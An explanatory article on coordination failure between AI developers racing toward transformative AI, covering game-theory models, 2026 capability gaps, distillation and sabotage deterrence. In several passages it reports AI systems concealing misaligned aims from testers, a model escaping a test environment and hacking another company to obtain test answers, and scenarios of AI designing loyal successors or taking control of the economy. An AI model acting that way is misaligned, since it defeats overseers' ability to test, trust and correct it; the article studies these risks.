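# Coordination failure between developers who reach transformative AI at about the same time

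## What does it mean for AI developers to fail to coordinate?

A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached by acting together. In AI, the parties are the companies and state programmes that build the most capable systems. The worry is that several of them will come close to building very powerful systems at about the same time. Each would prefer that everyone take the time to make those systems safe, but each also fears coming second, so they all hurry and run a risk that none of them wanted. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats this as a collective action problem between companies, and the same reasoning applies to governments.

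Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, AI qualifies if it could do all the work of human scientists on a technology of that importance, do most of the jobs that people held in 2016 at about the cost of human labor, or drive the transition itself, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

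Transformative AI does not have to match people at everything. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by definition, can do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. Most writing about AI races concerns AGI or superintelligence, and some of its conclusions depend on that choice. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, but it also points out that if AI spread gradually through economies, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Coming first would then matter less, and there would presumably be less temptation to hurry.

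Developers race when each goes faster, or takes more risk, because its rivals might reach transformative AI first. A fast-moving company that would act the same way without rivals is not racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a stricter definition, under which an actor races only if its actions are driven mainly by the aim of reaching AGI before others. By that definition, they judged that no race to AGI was yet under way.

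Developers reach transformative AI "at about the same time" when none is so far ahead that it can ignore the others, rather than when they arrive within a fixed number of months. If the leader spent as long on safety as it would like, another developer might overtake it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. It expresses how close they are as a capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size and is zero at perfect parity. The temptation to cut corners is strongest when the gap is near zero. When the gap is wide, the leader is far enough ahead to pause, although in one region of the model the laggard then takes the opportunity to keep racing.

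"Coordination" also has a narrower meaning, common in negotiations between governments. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use the word for parties that acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals separately and in parallel. They use "collaboration" for pursuing shared goals jointly, and "cooperation" for both. The statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul counts as coordination, since the signatories declared a shared intent without any joint effort to act on it. The American and British AI Safety Institutes collaborated when they tested systems together. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have not agreed on these terms, but the distinction is useful for rivals, who could agree on a slower pace without sharing any code. Signing a statement does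 not rule out a coordination failure, however, because the signatories can all still rush development.

### Careful or fast

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between being careful and going fast, without seeing the other's choice. Being careful means pacing, or advancing capabilities no faster than safety research and institutions can keep up, while going fast means taking resources away from safety to reach transformative AI first. The invented numbers below show how much each developer likes each outcome, with A's number first.

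| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. Going fast is one point better for A whatever B does, so it is A's dominant strategy. B has the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same ordering of payoffs, with a slightly different number for mutual racing, to present the view of people who favour racing before arguing against it.

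An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, so it is stable even when it is bad for everyone. In the careful–careful cell, either developer gains a point by switching to fast. In the two mixed cells, the careful developer gains by switching. Only fast–fast is an equilibrium, because a developer that switched to careful alone would drop from 1 to 0.

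Promises do little here, because A could believe B's promise completely and still do better by breaking its own. Repeated dealings between the same developers can sometimes sustain restraint. Otherwise, the remedy is enforcement. With these numbers, any penalty that reliably takes more than one point from a fast developer makes being careful the better choice, whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch only some offenders, the penalty must be larger. A penalty of 2 points works only if the chance of detection is above 50%, and a penalty of 4 points only if it is above 25%. Enforcement therefore depends on verification, which means checking that a party is keeping an agreement, using evidence that party cannot easily fake.

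Suppose the payoffs are the same except that going fast alone is worth 2 instead of 4, because a hastily built system could harm its developer as well as everyone else.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. Careful–careful is now an equilibrium, because a developer that left it would drop from 3 to 2. Fast–fast is still one too, because a developer that switched to being careful alone would drop from 1 to 0. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability *q*, then being careful is worth 3*q* to A and going fast is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Being careful is the better choice only when *q* is above one half, so two developers who both prefer the safe outcome will still race if each thinks the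 other has a 40% chance of being careful.

The remedy is assurance, because each side will keep this bargain without the threat of a penalty if it has good grounds to believe that the other will keep it too. A conditional commitment, a promise to act in a certain way provided that others do the same, works well here because a developer that sees the condition met wants to keep its promise. Verification still matters, but mostly as reassurance. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), a Yale essay that applies games of this kind to the United States and China, mistakenly calls cooperation the dominant strategy in a stag hunt. The mistake matters because if cooperation were dominant, each side would cooperate whatever it expected the other to do, and neither would need assurance.

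The dilemma goes away if the reward for racing alone falls far enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the losers, who might steal its models or sabotage its data centres, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A developer facing a careful rival then does equally well by racing or by being careful, so racing no longer dominates. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a general condition in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The dilemma lasts as long as the expected gain from speeding up against a careful rival exceeds the harm that a risky system would do to both developers. Once the harm is larger, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual haste.

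The third game is the first table with a different number changed. Going fast alone is worth 4 again, but if both developers go fast, the result is a disaster, worth −5 to each.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 | −5, −5 |

This is chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The best reply to a fast rival is now to be careful, since 0 beats −5, and the best reply to a careful rival is still to go fast. The game therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which one developer goes fast and the other is careful. Each developer would prefer to be the fast one. With these numbers, going fast is the better bet for any developer that puts the chance of its rival going fast below one in six, so if both are slightly overconfident that the other will be careful, both can end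 up going fast and getting −5.

In this game, the urgent task is to avoid a collision by settling beforehand who yields and on what terms, continuing to talk, and leaving both sides a way to back down late. Reaching careful–careful would also take enforcement, because either developer could still gain a point by going fast. Openness is useful in a stag hunt, but here it can also do harm. A developer that announces it has gone fast and cannot stop gives its rival a strong reason to yield, but if both developers try this, they end up at −5. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* gives the example of two states that have each built a superintelligence but not yet released it, when neither knows whether it will be beneficial or harmful.

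If both developers prefer fast–fast to careful–careful, racing isn't a coordination failure, and game theorists call the situation deadlock. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts out this way. In each round, two players earn 2 each if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Mutual safety gives both players more over the whole game only if the risk of disaster that unsafe players build up can exceed about 13%. People who think the dangers of haste are small will therefore see deadlock where others see a dilemma, and this explains much of the disagreement between those who want to race and those who want to slow down.

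Katzke and Futerman say that AI developers are in a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, at least when they are states that understand the dangers of superintelligence. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, pair capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. They also had a language model match 604 AI risks that involve several actors to six standard games, and the average risk fitted three of them. They made the matching generous on purpose, so that figure is probably high. Still, a contest that involves money, military power and a shared danger is unlikely to fit just one game. Governments need to know which game they are in, because one that relies on reassurance in a prisoner's dilemma invites its rival to take advantage, and one that opens with threats in a stag hunt may convince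 its rival that the race has begun.

### A race, and a system that nobody set out to build

In all of these tables, the developers know what they are choosing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a report on how technical research might lower the risk of human extinction, describes one failure where this is true and one where it is not.

The relevant coordination failure is an unsafe development race, in which two teams compete to build powerful AI in the hope of wealth or power, and each takes risks that society would consider irresponsible. Both may know that safety is hard and still move effort away from it to keep up. A team in a hurry is more likely to overlook how powerful its system has become, or to miss that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. (Critch and Krueger use "misaligned"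 only for an unstoppable system whose deployment humanity could not survive.) Security suffers too, because protections against theft and accidental release are hard to build in a rush.

The other kind of failure can happen without a race. In an example from Critch and Krueger, Group A deploys a powerful AI system to manage an online platform for machine learning development. People could still stop the system because it lacks a key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm and uses it to gain the missing ability. The system becomes "prepotent", meaning that its effects on the world would be at least as great as humanity's so far and no group of people could halt them. Nobody has worked to make the resulting system compatible with human survival, because nobody set out to build it, and neither group is solely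 responsible. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own local incentives and the danger comes from total emissions. They warn that the world could similarly accumulate "AI pollution".

Group A and Group B don't fit easily into any of the tables above. Each might have passed every reasonable check on its own product, and a penalty for cutting corners would not have applied to either. They lacked an assessment of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination, and a habit among developers of respecting such assessments. Still, a race makes this kind of accident more likely.

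In both cases, part of the problem is that developers do not fully understand what they have built. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. In principle, it could alert Group A to what its system might become, or help one developer judge whether a rival's system is as safe as the rival claims. Interpretability alone would not solve the problem for the two developers in the first table, who go fast despite fully understanding their situation.

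## How close together are the leading developers, and would they stay close?

In November 2026, Anthropic took a lead over OpenAI that lasted about a week. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the record set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two companies were roughly level again. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, three points below the leaders' 169, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

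In 2026, eight points on the index have corresponded to about four months of progress, so one point represents about two weeks and Fable 5.2's lead represented about ten weeks. Long leads have become rare. According to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Based on that record, a leader that stopped for six months to work on safety should expect to lose its lead.

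Who is ahead also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had the same weakness. It led overall in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but scored 164 for software engineering against 167 for Fable 5.1. A single score hides differences like this, and software engineering is probably the more useful skill for a company that wants AI to speed up its own research.

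Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tie on the index, but they were further apart in a test of real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results from 17 November for six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had found Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra level at 65%. That round had eleven tasks with one attempt at each, so luck may explain some of the later difference. But benchmarks tend to test work that is easy to grade, and companies sometimes train for them, so a tie on benchmarks is weak evidence that two models are equally useful.

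### Open models and China

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. Open-weight models limit how far behind anyone with enough chips can fall, because a newcomer can start from the best of them. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart rate the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, as equal to the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

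Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025, but by Epoch AI's measure it did not. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap might now grow to nine months, which is still well within the range since 2023.

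Ordinary users may hardly notice such a gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recorded March 2026 ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,449 for Alibaba on the Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 54-point difference means the stronger side wins about 58% of the time.

In compute, the two countries are much further apart. Bogaart and colleagues reported an estimate that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, which the chipmaker Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips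 were inside. They put the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

However, a count of chips in China understates what Chinese companies can use, because they also rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that drew on the *South China Morning Post*, put this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, nearly as much as Colossus 2, and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented capacity is also the easiest for Washington to cut off.

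### Models that nobody outside can test

These scores all come from models that outsiders can use. A developer's true position also depends on its deployment lag, the time between when it has a model internally and when outsiders can observe what the model can do. The lag can be short. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public two weeks later. But when Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, selected partners were already using it for that.

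The best outside look at internal models so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's machine-made summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. But METR's assessment window had closed on 16 March, so a company could still have had an internal model two months ahead of the public frontier at the time. A two-month lead is about as large as the public gaps between the leading companies, so nobody outside can be sure of their order. Rivals who cannot see each other's progress may also find it harder to hold back.

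### What keeps rivals close

Ideas spread easily between developers. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI later built its GPT models on it. A product can reveal a lot even when its maker publishes little, because it shows rivals what is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model and described how it was trained.

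Employees also carry knowledge between developers when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and California, where most of the leading American companies are based, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. Shared suppliers also help keep developers close together. Nvidia sells to most large developers, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and Google, so a better generation of hardware reaches several rivals at around the same time. American export controls on chips exist largely to keep China from getting the same hardware.

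Followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than working out independently how to get such answers, though the developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. It also needs access to the stronger model, so distillation only helps a follower catch up with what a leader has released.

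On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique. All of these people have an interest in the answer, and none offered a measurement of how much distillation has contributed.

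If distillation is the main reason Chinese models have stayed close to American ones, blocking it should make their lag grow. But *AI*, a newsletter commentary (Parekh, 2026), describes American moves in November 2026 against smuggled chips and chips rented abroad as well as distillation. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which of the three had been keeping them close.

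### What could pull them apart

The leading companies now use AI for a substantial part of their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company also reported in an October securities filing that its engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024 (covered in Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026).

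*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In September, OpenAI had reported that its coding agents were logging 3.1 workdays for every human workday (cited in Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself*).

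None of these numbers measures how much faster research is going. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would run 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. This estimate is crude, since AI also helps with work that people lead and does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. Still, to reach ten times the old speed, AI would have to eliminate 90% of the time that research takes, and that time includes waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend of earlier models, but Bogaart and colleagues warn against reading much into one data point. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now recommends that assessors analyse how far automation is accelerating progress inside each company, which would be a better guide than counts of code.

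Automated research could turn a short lead into a long one because the developer with the best model benefits first. Suppose a leader and a follower are three months apart and learn nothing from each other. Call the progress either makes in a month at normal speed one research-month. If both continue at normal speed, the follower stays three research-months behind. Now suppose each developer's research runs ten times as fast from the day it builds a system that can automate the work. The leader builds that system in month 0 and the follower in month 3.

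| Calendar month | Leader's progress since automation | Follower's progress, from the same point | Lead in research-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The follower is still three calendar months behind at the end, but those three months now hold ten times as much progress. Thirty months at normal speed is roughly the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024 and which scores 130 on Epoch AI's index, and Fable 5.2 at 174. (If each advance is harder to make than the last, thirty research-months will buy less than that.)

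If the follower in this example steals or copies the automated researcher after one month, the lead stops growing at 12 research-months instead of 30. A leader that expects this has a reason for secrecy, and the simplest approach is to use its best model for its own research and not sell it. That would keep rivals from distilling the model, but the leader would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

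A compute advantage could widen the lead further. At present a developer with fewer chips can partly make up for them with good researchers, but once AI systems do the research, the number of researchers depends on the number of chips. If the follower in the example could only speed up its research fivefold, the gap would keep growing. By month 12 it would be 75 research-months, and the follower would need another fifteen months to reach the leader's position at that point. This is why the compute gap between the United States and China may matter more than the gap between their models. Smuggling won't close the compute gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

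### Could a small lead be decisive?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic argument that one developer could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technology and other advantages great enough for it to dominate the world completely. Whether any developer does so depends largely on how far the leader is ahead of the next project and how long the takeoff lasts, where takeoff means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish before the rival has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it lasts some months, either outcome is possible.

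Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued that a leader could gain such an advantage without a sudden takeoff. The argument rests on analogies with history, in which a side with much more advanced technology could often overpower its rivals. When progress is very fast, a short lead can contain as much technological change as a long one did in the past, as in the table above. The leader also doesn't have to out-invent everyone else combined, because it can keep its own discoveries secret while using those that others publish or sell.

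One reply to Kokotajlo's argument is that rivals will have advanced AI too. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. On that view, companies and armies everywhere will already be using slightly weaker AI when the strongest system appears, which will make them much harder to overpower than the world of 2014 would have been. Kokotajlo's argument then holds only if the leader can stay far ahead of those weaker systems, which requires better secrecy than today's companies have managed.

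The other main reply is that turning knowledge into power takes time. In the example, the leader is thirty research-months ahead but has only three calendar months before the follower reaches the same point. New weapons need factories and tests, and a rival with nuclear missiles on submarines can retaliate in the meantime. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 but did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. A defender of Bostrom can answer that a superintelligence, unlike an atomic bomb, could help with everything, including planning its own use, and that an attack through computer networks needs no factory. The disagreement is largely about how much a developer could do in a few months with software alone, and no historical case settles that.

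The leading companies are weeks or months apart, and research is still far from running at ten times its old speed, so nobody is likely to hold a decisive lead at the end of 2026. But the argument that faster research could make a small lead decisive can do damage even if it is wrong. A developer that believes this argument will put a higher value on going fast alone, and its rivals, if they know this, will have less reason to expect restraint.

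## What could happen if several developers get there together?

If a small lead could be decisive, or if developers merely believe it could, a close finish might go wrong in several ways. Researchers have traced some of these step by step, and in most of the scenarios nobody wants the result. One failure can also lead to another, as when a hurried release provokes an attack.

### A careful developer hurries

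In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) compared AI developers to people racing across a minefield where a single mine could endanger them all. In his scenario, Company A is close to building very powerful AI and would like to take its time, but Company B is close behind, and each worries that the other will be less careful. A can't tell from its tests whether its system is misaligned, because training a system not to misbehave may only teach it to hide what it would do once people could no longer stop it. A releases the system anyway, because B might release something worse.

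Two companies can both release too early even if neither wants money or power. Suppose company A cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. It estimates a 10% risk from its own unfinished system and a 30% risk from company B's. Finishing the safety work would remove the risk from A's system, but there is an even chance that B would release first. Waiting therefore carries a 15% risk (half of 30%), against 10% for releasing now, so A releases. This assumes that whoever releases first can keep the other's system from doing harm. B makes the same estimates in reverse, so it hurries too. But they can't both be right about whose system is safer. If the true risk is 20% for each system, waiting carries a 10% risk and releasing carries 20%, so both should have waited. Karnofsky warned that developers would easily convince themselves that their own systems were safer.

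*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, puts a leading American company in A's position. Its researchers find evidence that their newest system is misaligned when a Chinese rival is about two months behind. The story then has two endings. In one, the company keeps using the system, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and humanity is wiped out. In the other, the company returns to a more transparent design and keeps control of its AI, but a handful of people end up with power that nobody can take from them.

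The danger depends on the evidence staying unclear. If A could show that systems like these were dangerous, B would have little reason to release one either, and smaller failures might provide the proof in time. An OpenAI model has already used unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, to find the test's answers. Developers can learn from failures they can see, but in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo worried more about hidden ones, since a capable misaligned system might conceal its aims until it no longer had to. He also expected that developers would have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to redo whole training runs, and that three months would be nowhere near enough. None of the leading companies is far enough ahead to stop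 for that long alone and keep its lead.

Karnofsky argued against careful developers stopping, because the careless ones would then end up with the most powerful systems. In his view, a developer confident that its system is safe should release it quickly, because safe AI can patch security holes and compete with dangerous systems for money and allies. This is a good argument for staying ahead, but it only helps a developer that can tell when its system is safe, which A could not do.

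### A rival attacks first

A developer that is behind could also try to stop the leader. A state that learns of a rival's progress towards superintelligence might fear domination by the rival, or fear that the rival will lose control of the system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes what the state could do about it, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or the supply chain for chips. (Whether international law permits this is a separate question.)

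In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of such attacks could deter every state from rushing to build superintelligence, because each would expect the others to wreck its project before it succeeded. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. One advantage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, is that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow its adversary while speeding itself up.

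Deterrence only works if each side can see what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge, and the lag between developing a system and deploying it gives some reason to agree.

The threat of sabotage deters racing only as far as saboteurs can tell fast projects from careful ones. If they observe poorly, they miss some fast projects and attack some careful ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual care might be worth 3 to each developer, going fast alone 4, and a sabotaged project 0. If saboteurs stop half of all fast projects and never hit a careful one, going fast is worth 2 on average and being careful is still worth 3. But if they also hit 40% of careful projects by mistake, being careful is worth only 1.8, and going fast is the better choice again.

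An attack also has to come before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares MAIM with an older proposal to enforce a treaty by bombing rogue data centres. That proposal already depended on outsiders being able to detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable. A company that secures its models against thieves may therefore unintentionally leave its country's rivals with missile strikes as their only option.

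*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended the proposal by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Most of the criticism does not refute that prediction, since states may well threaten sabotage even if the threat is a poor way to keep the peace.

### Obedient systems fail to reach a bargain

Even if nobody attacks and every developer builds AI that does what its owners want, these systems could still end up in a ruinous conflict, according to *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021), an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe in 1962, but they came close to one anyway. Torges thought that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have done so too. The article builds on Jesse Clifton's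 2019 research agenda on cooperation and conflict between transformative AI systems.

Conflict destroys things, so there is normally some way to divide what is at stake that both sides would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of why rational states may fail to agree on one. One reason is private information. Suppose two systems, X and Y, are negotiating over resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. X makes a single offer, and if Y rejects it they fight. Y has a 70% chance of winning everything if it is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak, and only Y knows which it is.

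A strong Y expects 60 from a fight (70 minus the 10 it loses by fighting), and a weak Y expects 20. If X offers 60, Y always accepts and X keeps 40. If X offers 20, a weak Y accepts and X keeps 80, but a strong Y fights, which leaves X with 20 on average. If Y is equally likely to be strong or weak, X averages 50 by offering 20, which is more than the 40 it keeps by offering 60. X therefore offers 20, and they fight half the time. Y cannot prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak Y would make the same announcement.

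The other reason is that neither side can commit to keeping a deal, which can cause a fight even when there are no secrets. Say X would win 70% of the time today, but Y is growing faster and next year the odds will be reversed. Fighting now is worth 60 to X and 20 to Y. A permanent division of 65 for X and 35 for Y would be better for both. But next year a fight would be worth only 20 to X, so Y could break its promise and demand the other 80. X foresees this and fights now. If automated research lets one developer pull away within months, strength could shift about this fast.

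Torges added that systems built separately may have different ideas of a fair deal. One might insist on equal shares and another on shares proportional to what each side contributed, and each might reject anything less to avoid being exploited. People differ in a similar way in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western students offered 42–48% on average, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. There is some evidence that people from different cultures cooperate less with each other, but Torges considered it weak because distrust of strangers could explain the lower cooperation.

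A close race makes coordination failure more likely because each developer settles its system's design before seeing the other's. A developer well behind the leader can see how the leader's system bargains and design its own to fit. Torges therefore wanted developers to agree in advance, either on compatible systems or on a single joint one. Torges thought developers would find this easier than their AI systems would, because the developers don't yet know which arrangement would favour them.

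Advanced systems might be much better at bargaining than this suggests. They could perhaps reason their way to a shared rule, or inspect one another's code, which would expose private information and make promises credible. Torges doubted that reasoning would be enough, because any rule favours someone, so the systems would first have to bargain over which rule to use. Inspection looks like a better answer to Fearon's two problems, but states would have to let a rival inspect their military AI.

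### The economy runs away from its owners

Coordination can also fail gradually, without a fight or a single reckless release. An earlier report by Critch and Krueger described a dangerous system that nobody set out to build. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 post by Critch, imagines an entire economy developing that way. Companies adopt AI tools that recommend more profitable decisions. Soon the tools manage staff directly, and then they replace the managers. Companies that automate more can respond faster, so they take business from those that still wait for people to decide. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and become what Critch calls a "production web". People depend on its goods but no longer understand it well enough to regulate it. Eventually the web uses up things people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

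A company that slowed down would only lose its customers, and no single deployment looks like the mistake. But if the systems really did what their owners wanted, it is unclear why the owners would let the economy develop in a way that killed them. They could ask the systems where the economy was heading, and governments have restricted profitable industries before, so perhaps the AI in Critch's story is misaligned after all.

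Still, a warning helps little if acting on it requires thousands of companies and many governments to agree, as climate change has shown. People may also have less influence by then. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo expects that once AI does nearly all the work, governments will have less incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". That makes the middle of Critch's story, in which people lose control of the economy, easier to believe than its ending.

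### Governments agree to slow down

In July 2026, AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario for avoiding these outcomes. It sets out "Plan A", which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so that neither has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead. They ban the rapid progress that would come from automating AI research, and they make developers publish how they train their models. Companies in several countries then catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at AI that outperforms top human experts, and a huge number of these systems work on how to make superintelligence safe. The pause can last until that problem is solved.

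The most unusual part of Plan A covers what happens if the deal collapses. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so a new race would start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute and go faster than the old one. To prevent this, the two sides would destroy any compute added since the deal. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or they might build them in third countries, such as Mongolia for American ones and Canada for Chinese ones, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. This is deterrence by sabotage again, but both sides have agreed to it and know what they could lose.

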